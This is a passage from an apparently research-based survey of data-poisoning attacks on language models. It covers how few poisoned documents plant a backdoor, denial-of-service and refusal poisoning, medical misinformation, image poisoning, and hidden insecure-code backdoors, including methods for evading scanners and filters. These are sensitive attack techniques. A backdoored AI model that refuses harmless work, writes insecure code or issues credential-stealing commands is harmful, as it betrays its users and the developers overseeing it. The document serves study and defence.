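The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so the point at which the backdoor formed shows how many of them a model had trained on by then. In models given 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 of them. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models given 250, it began to climb at 55 to 60 per cent of training, after roughly 140 to 150. The models given only 100 may therefore have finished training just before the backdoor would have formed.

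The 250 documents held only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Controlling 0.1 per cent of it would have taken far more:

0.1 per cent of 260 billion = 260 million tokens ≈ 155,000 documents

An attacker who planned to poison 0.1 per cent of the corpus would have written about 620 times as much as the attack needed. This comparison overstates the advance, because Zhang and colleagues had already succeeded with 0.001 per cent, which in this corpus would be about 1,550 documents. The larger difference is in how the number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001 per cent is about 60,000 documents, but the attacker would still need only 250 if the count stays constant at that scale, which this study did not test.

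### Why clean text doesn't dilute the poison

More clean text dilutes general damage, but it need not dilute a backdoor, which depends on what the model learns to expect after the trigger. Let t be the trigger and y something that might come after it. In the training data, y follows t with the frequency

p(y | t) = ( P(t, y) + C(t, y) ) / ( P(t) + C(t) )

P(t) is the number of times the trigger occurs in poisoned documents, and P(t, y) is the number of those times that y comes next. C(t) and C(t, y) are the same counts for clean documents. If the attacker invents a string that nobody else uses, both clean counts are zero and the frequency of y after the trigger is P(t, y) / P(t). This frequency doesn't depend on the size of the clean corpus, so even another trillion tokens of clean text would teach the model nothing about what comes after the trigger.

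When a trigger phrase also appears in clean documents, the poisoned share of the documents containing that phrase matters, rather than the poisoned share of the whole corpus. Suppose one clean document in a million contains the phrase. The largest corpus in the study is equivalent to about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones, so about 155 clean documents would contain the phrase, and the 250 poisoned documents would make up 62 per cent of the total. In a corpus ten times as large, they would make up 14 per cent.

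The formula describes the data, but a model doesn't learn its data perfectly. Taken literally, the formula implies that one poisoned document would be enough, yet 100 were too few. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of text, so the model must be trained on the trigger many times before its behaviour changes. A bigger corpus requires more steps, but if the batch size and step size stay similar, each poisoned document changes the weights about as much as it would in a shorter training run.

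The gaps between poisoned documents do get longer as training sets grow with model size. With 250 poisoned documents, one appeared about every 48 million tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's training data, and about every billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The largest models still acquired the backdoor after slightly fewer poisoned documents than the smallest model did, even though the longer stretches of clean text might have erased what they had learned. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for whatever they forget in the gaps.

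### A different behaviour, and a different stage

The team also tested the switch from English to German, which, unlike gibberish, requires coherent output. To save computing time, they used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. They trained models for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched to German about equally often, whatever the rate.

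They then took checkpoints from early in, midway through and near the end of Pythia's pretraining and trained each one on several batches containing only poisoned samples. After four batches at the same learning rate (the size of each training step), all three had learned the backdoor well. The last checkpoint had already seen four times as much clean text as the first, but this did not protect it.

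Four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,100 samples, so the number needed is not always 250. Concentrating the poison in a few batches probably made it less efficient. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack required more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to be trained on poisoned data over a certain number of successive updates. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would spread them across many batches without trying, which is the more efficient arrangement.

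The backdoor was also hard to notice in ordinary use. After further clean training, one poisoned Pythia model scored within a point of the original on all eight standard tests. Just after poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this became rarer with more clean training.

The fine-tuning experiments used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and did not test denial of service. Llama learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned either to do the same or to switch to German. In the German experiments, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety samples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

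The amount of clean data did have a slight effect in fine-tuning. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit as well, so the precise shape means little. The learning rate mattered much more than the clean data did. When they raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of samples needed to pass 80 per cent fell from 90 to 20. The count therefore depends on choices that the developer makes and the attacker usually can't see.

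### Answers that do not stop

Gibberish ruins an answer, but the model still finishes it. A model normally ends its answer by producing a special end marker, and it learns when to do so from its fine-tuning examples. If it doesn't produce the marker, it continues until it reaches a limit on output length, which also uses up the operator's computing time.

In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tried to get endless answers through prompts alone. They gave seven models 125 requests for very long outputs, such as repeating a word thousands of times. The answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. They concluded that a model won't write much more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data, which suggested that adding one very long example might remove this limit.

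The researchers tested this attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. They used nine normal examples and one request for repetition with an answer of the maximum length. The training cost less than a dollar. On 100 new requests for repetition, the average answer grew from 489 tokens to 16,384 for GPT-4o and from 584 to 16,384 for GPT-4o mini. That was the most either model could write, so every answer must have reached the limit. The length and quality of answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

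The figures of one poisoned sample and 250 documents aren't comparable, because the one sample made up a tenth of its dataset and the model trained on that dataset five times. The trigger was a plain request to repeat something, so it wasn't hidden, and the model overdid what the user had asked for. Gao and colleagues imagine an attacker who fine-tunes a model, offers it in OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, and then sends the requests himself.

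Long answers could be expensive for the operator. GPT-4o's answers to one set of ordinary requests averaged about 320 tokens. If one request in a hundred produced 16,384 tokens instead, total output would rise by about half. Gao and colleagues measured the length of answers, not the speed of the service, so slower service for other users is an inference. An operator could reduce the damage by setting a lower limit on length.

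They also built versions with a hidden trigger, a phrase mentioning a particular year, assuming that the attacker trains the model and publishes it. They poisoned 1 per cent of a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples and trained four open models, three from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral. Only leaving the end marker out of the poisoned answers had almost no effect on the Llama models. When the answers also followed a pattern that could continue indefinitely, such as counting, the trigger produced average outputs of between 3,000 and 9,700 tokens, compared with below 160 without poison.

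The longest outputs, which averaged between 13,700 and 16,384 tokens, came from changing the training objective to penalise the end marker directly. An attacker who only supplies data can't change the objective, and may not even be able to leave out the end marker, because training software usually adds it.

A hidden trigger can also make agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, get stuck partway through a task. Gao and colleagues trained some to write programs that loop forever, some to issue a command that waits almost indefinitely, and some to keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button doesn't work. The attack succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of triggered cases. Poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of the training data for the programming agents and 20 per cent for the other two kinds. A time limit on the program would stop an endless loop, but a limit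 on answer length would not, because the program can be short.

### Does the count hold for harder behaviours and larger models?

The gibberish and German backdoors are simple, and 13 billion weights is small for a language model today. Souly and colleagues also didn't give their 72 models the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product, although Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor had survived a version of it. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection for agents. The result makes poisoning more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the largest models a complex routine for stealing data.

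Newer experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but their figures are very different. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to add a command that steals the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026. They did 161 training runs, each with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90 per cent, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Most runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples reached that rate.

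This agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning. Near the threshold, success rates depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same mixture of data but different random seeds ended with rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

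The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful models issued the malicious command on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The trigger was one year among several, and the model needed clean examples with other years to learn when to behave normally, so clean data can help the attacker.

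Two further measurements come from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which includes a simple fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as the trigger.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), including researchers from both earlier pretraining studies, attempted a harder attack on pretraining. They trained an agent from scratch and tried to make it run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20 per cent.

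| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | The attacker's chosen answer | 90 gave 91% success on average |
| *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | The attacker's chosen output | Sharp rise between 640 and 832, 100% by 896 |
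| Pallakonda and colleagues | An added malicious command | None worked below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | A malicious command from an agent | 2,500 gave 1.4% success |

The table suggests that more complicated behaviour needs more poison, but it can't establish this, because the experiments also differ in their models, learning rates and definitions of success. The two pretraining studies are especially hard to compare. Hu and colleagues' documents were short, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues also tested the agent after all of its fine-tuning, which may have removed some of the backdoor, while Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish before any fine-tuning. The 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run. None of the newer experiments repeats the gibberish test on a model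 with more than 13 billion weights.

### Does the result help attackers or defenders?

Souly and colleagues considered whether publishing the result would encourage attacks, and they argue that it helps defenders more. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the finished model, adapting the search to what they find. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

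Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. However, if a model needs many separate updates to learn a backdoor, one very long page might be less effective than 250 short ones, and the study did not test this.

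Defenders benefit from moving second only if they inspect the data and can recognise poisoned text. The order of moves also becomes less clear over several generations of models, since an attacker can study a released model and publish different text before the next one is trained. Hu and colleagues emphasise how thorough a filter has to be when the poison is so scarce. In the gibberish experiments, a filter that removed 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the backdoor to form. With 1,000 poisoned documents, the filter would have to remove 90 per cent to leave the same number, and writing the extra 750 would take the attacker very little effort. Random text is at least conspicuous, and Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch it.

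## Can poisoning block one task and leave the rest working?

A task is blocked if the model refuses one kind of request, or gives wrong or empty answers to it, but still passes its general tests. The requests might share a subject, client, language or type of job, such as summarising contracts. Experiments published between 2023 and 2025 each demonstrate part of this harm.

General tests miss a blocked task because their scores average over many subjects. If a share w of the questions concerns the blocked subject, and accuracy on those questions falls by d percentage points, the overall score falls by w × d points. For example, if one question in 200 is about tax law and the model's accuracy on those questions drops from 80 per cent to zero, the overall score falls by 0.4 points, which a developer could easily put down to chance.

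An attacker can train the model to refuse by planting examples in which an assistant declines to answer, or to make errors by planting text that is wrong about the subject. The attacker can also make a phrase trigger the failure, so that the model fails at any task containing that phrase. As in the earlier example of Finnish translation, refusals harm availability and plausible errors harm integrity.

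### Refusals with plausible reasons

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attempt to make a model refuse harmless requests, using a method called AutoPoison. The researchers took a public fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples and replaced between 1 and 10 per cent of the answers with refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each giving a reason that fitted the question. They then trained three of Meta's OPT models on the poisoned data, the largest with 6.7 billion weights.

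The poisoned models produced new refusals to questions that were not in their training data. One refused to name the largest American state, citing a lack of access to real-time information, and refused to explain how to fix an air conditioner, citing a lack of access to the machine. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a single stock apology. Those models gave fewer refusals with reasons as the amount of poisoned data rose.

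The tailored refusals were also hard to spot in the data. Their average perplexity was 3.68, compared with 3.90 for the original answers and 8.32 for the stock apology, so a filter for odd text would pass them. A filter for unhelpful text might do better, because GPT-4, as a judge, rated the refusals 4.36 on average and the original answers 8.07.

In this experiment, the researchers chose the poisoned questions at random, so the models learned to refuse requests of all kinds more often. To block one subject, an attacker would have to limit the refusals to that subject, and the model would have to learn which requests belong to it. The backdoor experiments suggest that models can learn such distinctions, but AutoPoison did not test this.

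The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is also weak. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 25.4 per cent both before and after the strongest refusal attack. Guessing on the exam's four-option questions would earn about 25 per cent, so the score could hardly have fallen even if the attack had damaged the model's general knowledge.

These results are dated, since the OPT models were far weaker than the assistants that companies deploy in 2026. In a related attack that taught models to mention a brand name, the newest model in the study, Llama 2 7B, was more resistant than two older models of similar size at poisoning rates of 5 per cent or less. Within the OPT family, though, larger models were more susceptible to this attack, so the study is not a clear guide to how today's models would respond.

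### A phrase that spoils any task

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made the failure depend on a phrase in the input. They trained Tk-Instruct, an open family of instruction-following models with 770 million to 11 billion weights, on 756 tasks. They added examples to some of these tasks that contained the phrase and had an answer that only repeated it. They then inserted the phrase into the inputs of 119 tasks that the models had not trained on.

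Scores on those unseen tasks fell by 39.3 points on average. An unpoisoned model also lost about 8 points, because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong, so the poison accounts for roughly 30 points of the fall. The poisoned models' answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model, and seldom repeated the phrase as their training examples had. This attack resembles the gibberish backdoors of the previous section, except that the trigger can be something ordinary people write. If the trigger is a politician's name, a news agency's poisoned assistant would fail to translate, summarise or classify any article about him but would handle other news normally.

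The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than without poison. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. With 18 tasks, the drop varied by chance from 8 to 43.5 points. Presumably a model has to be trained on the phrase in many tasks to learn something about the phrase itself rather than about those particular tasks.

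The study is best known for the claim that 100 poisoned examples are enough. The detailed results for that number come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers taught the model to make errors instead of giving useless answers. They trained it to judge hostile text as friendly whenever the text mentioned James Bond. The training data consisted of ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2 per cent. The 3-billion-weight model then misjudged 92.8 per cent of hostile texts that contained the name, across thirteen tests it had not trained on. Some of these tests concerned threats and hate speech, so a moderation system built on such a model could let through a threat that mentions James Bond.

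The most effective version used poisoned examples with wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might notice. But when every label was correct, 100 poisoned examples still produced a misjudgement rate of 55.6 per cent, and 400 produced 77.6 per cent.

Larger models were easier to mislead about James Bond, but on the unseen tasks the 11-billion-parameter model lost fewer points than the smallest model (25 versus 36.9). These experiments don't show whether a much larger model would be more or less vulnerable.

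### False medical text

Both of these attacks used fine-tuning data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned pretraining data, replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used public corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers but matched unpoisoned models on the usual medical benchmarks.

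In a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, the researchers say that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost five dollars to generate, and that harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent. It is unclear from the quotation whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. According to the technology news site TechSpot, more than 7 per cent of the answers at this level of poisoning contained incorrect information. When the corpus contained more poison, the damage also spread to medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

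This is a weaker effect than blocking a task, because most of the answers were still correct. The headline of Tangermann's article overstates it by calling the whole model compromised. But even a small rise in errors is serious if patients act on the answers, and the benchmarks did not detect this one. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the primary evidence that a medical model is safe. It also argues that for systems that retrieve documents, malicious instructions in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

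Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that were right, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about one warning in five was false.

### Why a narrow target is cheap

As with a trigger phrase that also occurs in clean documents, only honest text about the target dilutes the poison. If P poisoned pages and C honest pages deal with a subject, the poisoned share of that subject is

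s = P / (P + C)

Take an invented example. Tidewheel is a little-used software library for drawing up timetables, and 500 honest web pages discuss it. Its time limits are in milliseconds. Somebody who dislikes the project publishes 1,000 pages that use the library as if the limits were in seconds. In a corpus of five billion pages, the poisoning rate is 0.00002 per cent, but two thirds of everything the model reads about Tidewheel is now wrong. The same effort would achieve very little against a popular library:

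| Honest pages on the library | Poisoned share after 1,000 planted pages |
|---|---|
| 500 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

An ideal learner trained only on these pages would give the wrong unit two times in three if it chose answers in proportion to their probability. If it always gave the most likely answer, as many systems nearly do, it would be wrong every time. In that case, the 501st planted page would switch the answer from right to wrong by putting the planted pages in the majority, and adding more would have no further effect.

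Some honest pages protect the library more than others. If only 40 of the 500 mention time limits, 96 per cent of the relevant passages are poisoned. In other ways, the formula makes the attack look too easy. If the 1,000 planted pages resemble one another, the developer might remove near-duplicates and leave only 100 of them, or 17 per cent of the total. A developer who repeats the official documentation several times during training raises C. The planted pages may also have less effect if the model has learned about hundreds of similar libraries and nearly all of them count in milliseconds.

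The formula also explains why the required dose seems to scale differently in different studies. For Souly and colleagues' trigger, C was zero, so the number of documents they needed did not grow with the corpus. Vaccines are a common subject, and a corpus twice as large will contain about twice as much honest text about them. Alber and colleagues therefore assumed that the dose would have to grow with the corpus. In a passage TechSpot quotes, they estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars.

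TechSpot reports that The Pile contained over 14 million references to the study's 60 medical topics, or about 230,000 per topic. If vaccines were a typical topic, 2,000 false articles would make up at most a few per cent of the text about them. That small share may be why harmful answers rose only modestly.

### A measurement from image generators

The clearest measurement of how much training data each topic takes up comes from systems that draw pictures from a written description. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) wanted to help artists deter companies from training on their work without permission. They examined 600 million captioned images and found that over 92 per cent of the nouns in the captions were each linked to less than 0.04 per cent of the images. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1 per cent.

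The researchers altered images so that they looked normal to people but resembled something else to the model. About 100 altered images of one concept were enough to make an image generator draw the wrong thing, such as a cow for every car. The number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, as the topic-share argument predicts. On average, it was only 2 per cent of the number of related clean images. So few were enough because clean images of the same concept differ in many ways and their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the altered images all pushed the model in the same direction. Nobody can alter words as invisibly as pixels, so the 2 per cent figure should not be applied to language models.

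Poisoning one concept also damaged related ones. The researchers poisoned a concept with 100 images and tested others at increasing distances from it in meaning. The generator failed on 85 per cent of prompts for the poisoned concept, 76 per cent for its closest neighbours, 69 per cent for the next group and 22 per cent for the one after that. It failed on 5 per cent of prompts for distant concepts, which is normal for an unpoisoned model. A user could not avoid the damage to "dog" by asking for a "puppy" instead. An attacker may therefore struggle to block only one subject, and failures on neighbouring subjects could reveal the attack.

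Many narrow attacks together damaged the whole model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model produced poor images even of subjects they hadn't targeted, and with 500 concepts its output was close to random noise. This general damage required many poisoned images. The 250 attacks used 25,000 of them alongside only 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data used to update the model was poisoned. For a model trained from scratch on a million images, similar damage took 500 poisoned concepts, or about 5 per cent of the data.

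### Erased or suppressed?

A model that fails at a task may have lost the ability, or the ability may still be there but suppressed. A little training should restore a suppressed ability, but the developer has to teach a lost one again.

The phrase attack seems to suppress abilities without removing them. Without the phrase, Wan and colleagues' poisoned model scored 47.4 on the unseen tasks, compared with 46.2 for the unpoisoned one, so it could evidently still do them. Taught refusals probably work the same way, since training on a few thousand refusals is unlikely to erase what a model learned in pretraining. The AutoPoison tests can't confirm this, because the model tested had so little knowledge to begin with.

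A model pretrained on false text may never have learned the right answer. A model trained on the Tidewheel pages has probably learned both units and outputs the more common one. If the poisoned pages had outnumbered the accurate pages by a hundred to one, there might be no correct answer to recover from the model.

General clean data is a poor remedy for narrow damage because little of it concerns the damaged subject. TechSpot reports that neither changes to the prompt nor instruction tuning repaired the medical models, but ordinary instruction examples contain very little about vaccines. Shan and colleagues poisoned an image generator with 500 images, trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, and found that it still failed on 84 per cent of prompts for the poisoned concept. Even a concept as common as "dog" would appear in only about 200 of those clean images. Although the damage persisted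 in both cases, neither result shows that the ability was gone.

A better test is to train the model on part of the subject and test it on the rest. Tidewheel's maintainers could fine-tune a model on correct answers about 50 of the library's functions and ask it about 50 others. If it also improves on the second 50, the model probably had the knowledge all along, because the new examples did not supply it. If it improves only on the first 50, the model has to learn the library again.

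### Caution, ignorance or sabotage

A refusal alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Unpoisoned models refuse harmless requests and get obscure facts wrong. Safety training may lead a model to decline a chemistry homework question that resembles a dangerous one. Developers also block some subjects on purpose. DeepSeek's models, for example, decline some politically sensitive questions.

Targeted poisoning can be hard to notice because its effects resemble ordinary failures. The subjects that are easiest to poison are those with little clean text, and an unpoisoned model is also least reliable on these. Anyone who asks an assistant about Tidewheel expects some mistakes. The excuses that AutoPoison taught models to give are also familiar, since many assistants truthfully explain that they lack current information or cannot inspect a user's equipment.

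Comparisons can narrow down the cause. If an assistant refuses every question about one insurer but answers the same questions about a rival of similar size, general caution is probably not the cause. A model that lacks the facts tends to give different wrong answers on different attempts, while one trained on planted text that repeats a single claim should give the same wrong answer each time, as would one trained on honest websites that share a common misconception. The developer can also compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, or with a small model trained without the suspect pages. This can trace the fault to particular data, but it can't establish a motive.

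These comparisons work only if someone suspects the right subject. If a blocked task affects 200 of a service's million users, the developer may receive only a few complaints, each of which looks like an ordinary mistake.

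## How does poisoned data teach a model to write insecure code?

A coding assistant suggests what programmers usually write in the same situation. If an attacker plants enough files in which programmers seem to make an insecure choice, the model learns to suggest that choice.

Researchers first showed in 2020 that poisoned data can teach a model to write insecure code, and much of the later work has focused on hiding the poison. The amount of harm the poison adds is harder to determine, because unpoisoned models also write a good deal of insecure code.

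### Why code is a good target

Models learn to program largely from public repositories, and the owner of a repository can put anything in it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed that planted files could change what a code-completion model suggests. Developers of such models often choose repositories by popularity, but this gives limited protection because some websites sell stars, the approval marks that GitHub users award. In the published version of their study, Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars were enough to place a Python repository among the top 5,000.

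Insecure programs also tend to pass their tests, because most tests check whether a program does its job. A login page that stores passwords insecurely still lets customers in. The weakness matters only when someone attacks it, and by then the programmer may have forgotten that an assistant suggested the code.

A small amount of poison is enough here, as in the Tidewheel example, because the training data contains little clean text on the same subject. Only 2 per cent of the 2,800 repositories in Schuster and colleagues' training corpus, or about 56, contained code that chose a mode for AES, a widely used cipher. Even if each of those contained five such files, the 800 that the researchers planted would have made up 74 per cent of the total.

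Programmers may also trust the suggestions too much. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

### How the wrong mode leaks a secret

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or 16 letters of English. To encrypt anything longer, a programmer has to choose a mode, which is a rule for applying the cipher to one block after another. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), encrypts every block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text become identical blocks of ciphertext.

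Suppose a clinic encrypts 1,000 test results in this way, each padded to fill exactly one block. A thief who copies the file can't decrypt any of it, but he sees that one block occurs 970 times and another 30 times. If the test is for a rare disease, he can guess which block means "positive". If he also knows the order of the patients, he can read everybody's result without the key.

A common alternative, CBC, mixes each block with the ciphertext of the previous block before encrypting it, and mixes the first block with a starting value that should be random. Identical blocks of plaintext then produce ciphertext that looks unrelated. The code for the two modes differs by little more than the mode's name. Both modes encrypt the file and recover it exactly, so a test that encrypts and then decrypts some text would pass with either one.

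However, choosing CBC isn't enough to make a program secure. Two of the three real projects in Schuster and colleagues' case studies used CBC but contained other encryption mistakes.

### From an unlikely suggestion to the first one

Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion systems, one that used GPT-2 and a smaller one called Pythia, which is unrelated to the Pythia language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Schuster's team tried to make the systems suggest insecure code that used ECB mode for encryption, an outdated version of the SSL protocol for protecting connections, or too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into a key.

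The attacker in this study couldn't type into the victim's editor, so the trigger was the line of code where the programmer makes the security choice. One version of the attack aimed to make the model give the insecure suggestion to everyone, and the other only within a chosen project, which the model could recognise by features such as a distinctive comment or the name of one of the project's modules.

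In the best-known result, GPT-2 went from never suggesting ECB first to suggesting it first in 73.6 per cent of cases in the targeted projects, or in 100 per cent of cases in all projects when the attack targeted everyone. (The 2020 version of the study gave 60 and 75 per cent.) These figures come from model poisoning, in which the researchers trained the finished model further on the planted files. The table shows how often the insecure option came first when they only added the files to the training data.

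| Insecure option | Before poisoning | Attack on everybody | Attack on one project: inside it | Attack on one project: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0% | 100% | 49.5% | 22% |
| Outdated SSL | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25% |
| Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

Data poisoning worked about as well as model poisoning for attacks on all programmers, but it was much less precise. When the attack targeted one project, the insecure option also came first in other projects in less than 1 per cent of cases after model poisoning, compared with more than a fifth after data poisoning. The attacker would be more likely to get caught, and programmers he wasn't targeting would also receive bad advice.

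Results for the Pythia system varied widely. Data poisoning never made ECB its first suggestion, but an attack on one project's SSL version succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases in that project and 11.7 per cent elsewhere. Success against one model therefore doesn't reliably predict success against another.

General accuracy didn't reveal the attack. The poisoned GPT-2 models included the programmer's actual choice among their first five suggestions in 92.6 to 92.9 per cent of cases, compared with 92.7 per cent for the clean model. The damage was easier to see when the researchers tested other uses of the software modules targeted by the attack. Accuracy there fell from 60 to 50 per cent for encryption and from 41 to 29 per cent for SSL. A developer who tests security libraries separately would have a better chance of noticing a problem.

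### Taking the evidence out of the data

The planted files in this attack contained the insecure choice in plain code, so a defender could search for it. Static analysis tools search by reading a program without running it and comparing it with rules for known weaknesses. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran an existing rule from one such tool on this kind of poison and found every planted file.

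They then developed two attacks that avoid this check. The first, Covert, put the planted material in the comments and documentation inside code files, which scanners generally ignore but a language model learns from. The second, TrojanPuzzle, also left the most suspicious part of the insecure code out of the training data. The model learned to fill in the missing part with a word from the programmer's own file.

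The researchers poisoned 0.2 per cent of a fine-tuning set, trained a model with 350 million weights on it, and asked for ten suggestions for each relevant prompt. The older attack produced at least one insecure suggestion for 41.9 per cent of the prompts, Covert for 41.3 per cent and TrojanPuzzle for 20.4 per cent. Hiding the poison in comments barely reduced the attack's success, but leaving out part of the insecure code roughly halved it.

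To detect Covert, a defender has to search comments as well as code. Even a search of every line for a known insecure instruction can miss data poisoned by TrojanPuzzle. Deleting all comments before training would defeat both attacks, but it would also make the assistant less capable, because comments help a model learn what code is for.

The defender could still scan the model's suggestions, because they contained the complete insecure code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, designed an attack called CodeBreaker to defeat this check as well. It disguises the weakness so that the scanners they tried and GPT-4 did not flag it in either the planted files or the model's suggestions. Clean scans of the training data and the output are therefore weaker evidence that the code is secure.

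These disguises worked against particular tools, so a developer who keeps the training data may still find the poisoned data by scanning again later with better rules.

### When the trigger is the programmer's formatting

A backdoor aimed at one company needs a trigger that the company's programmers supply without knowing it. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of their code as the trigger. Python programmers can break lines and place brackets in different ways without changing what a program does, and many teams use a formatting tool to keep their layout consistent. Of the popular Python projects examined in the paper, 68 per cent require contributors to follow a particular style.

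Tran and colleagues define the attack in terms of a detector d, which returns 1 if a piece of code contains the chosen weakness and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants a model that makes this sum as large as possible:

S = P( d(output) = 1 | trigger present ) + P( d(output) = 0 | trigger absent )

The definition also fits the earlier attacks if "trigger" means a project's name or a line that chooses a cipher. A perfect backdoor scores 2. A model that ignores the trigger scores 1, whether it always writes the weakness or never does, so the score measures both how insecure the model's code is and how selectively the model writes it.

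The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, separately for each of five weaknesses. They classified these by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that numbers types of software weakness. The table shows how often the poisoned model wrote the chosen weakness when the trigger style was present. The three test sets were scripts generated for the study, real scripts that give an opportunity for the weakness, and randomly chosen real scripts.

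| Weakness | Generated scripts | Suitable real scripts | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input not checked properly (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| User input run as a system command (CWE-78) | 93% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| User input run as code in a web page (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| User input run as a database command (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1% |

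The original model wrote the first weakness in only 1.9 per cent of scripts in the trigger style. Without that style, the poisoned model did so in 3.2 per cent, which gives a selectivity score of 1.92. For database commands in random scripts, the score is 1.01, so the backdoor was practically absent. That may be because most random scripts don't use a database, so the model had no opportunity to write insecure commands. The 83.2 per cent for web pages is odd, because most random scripts presumably don't produce web pages either. Perhaps the model added web code that nobody wanted, which a programmer would surely notice.

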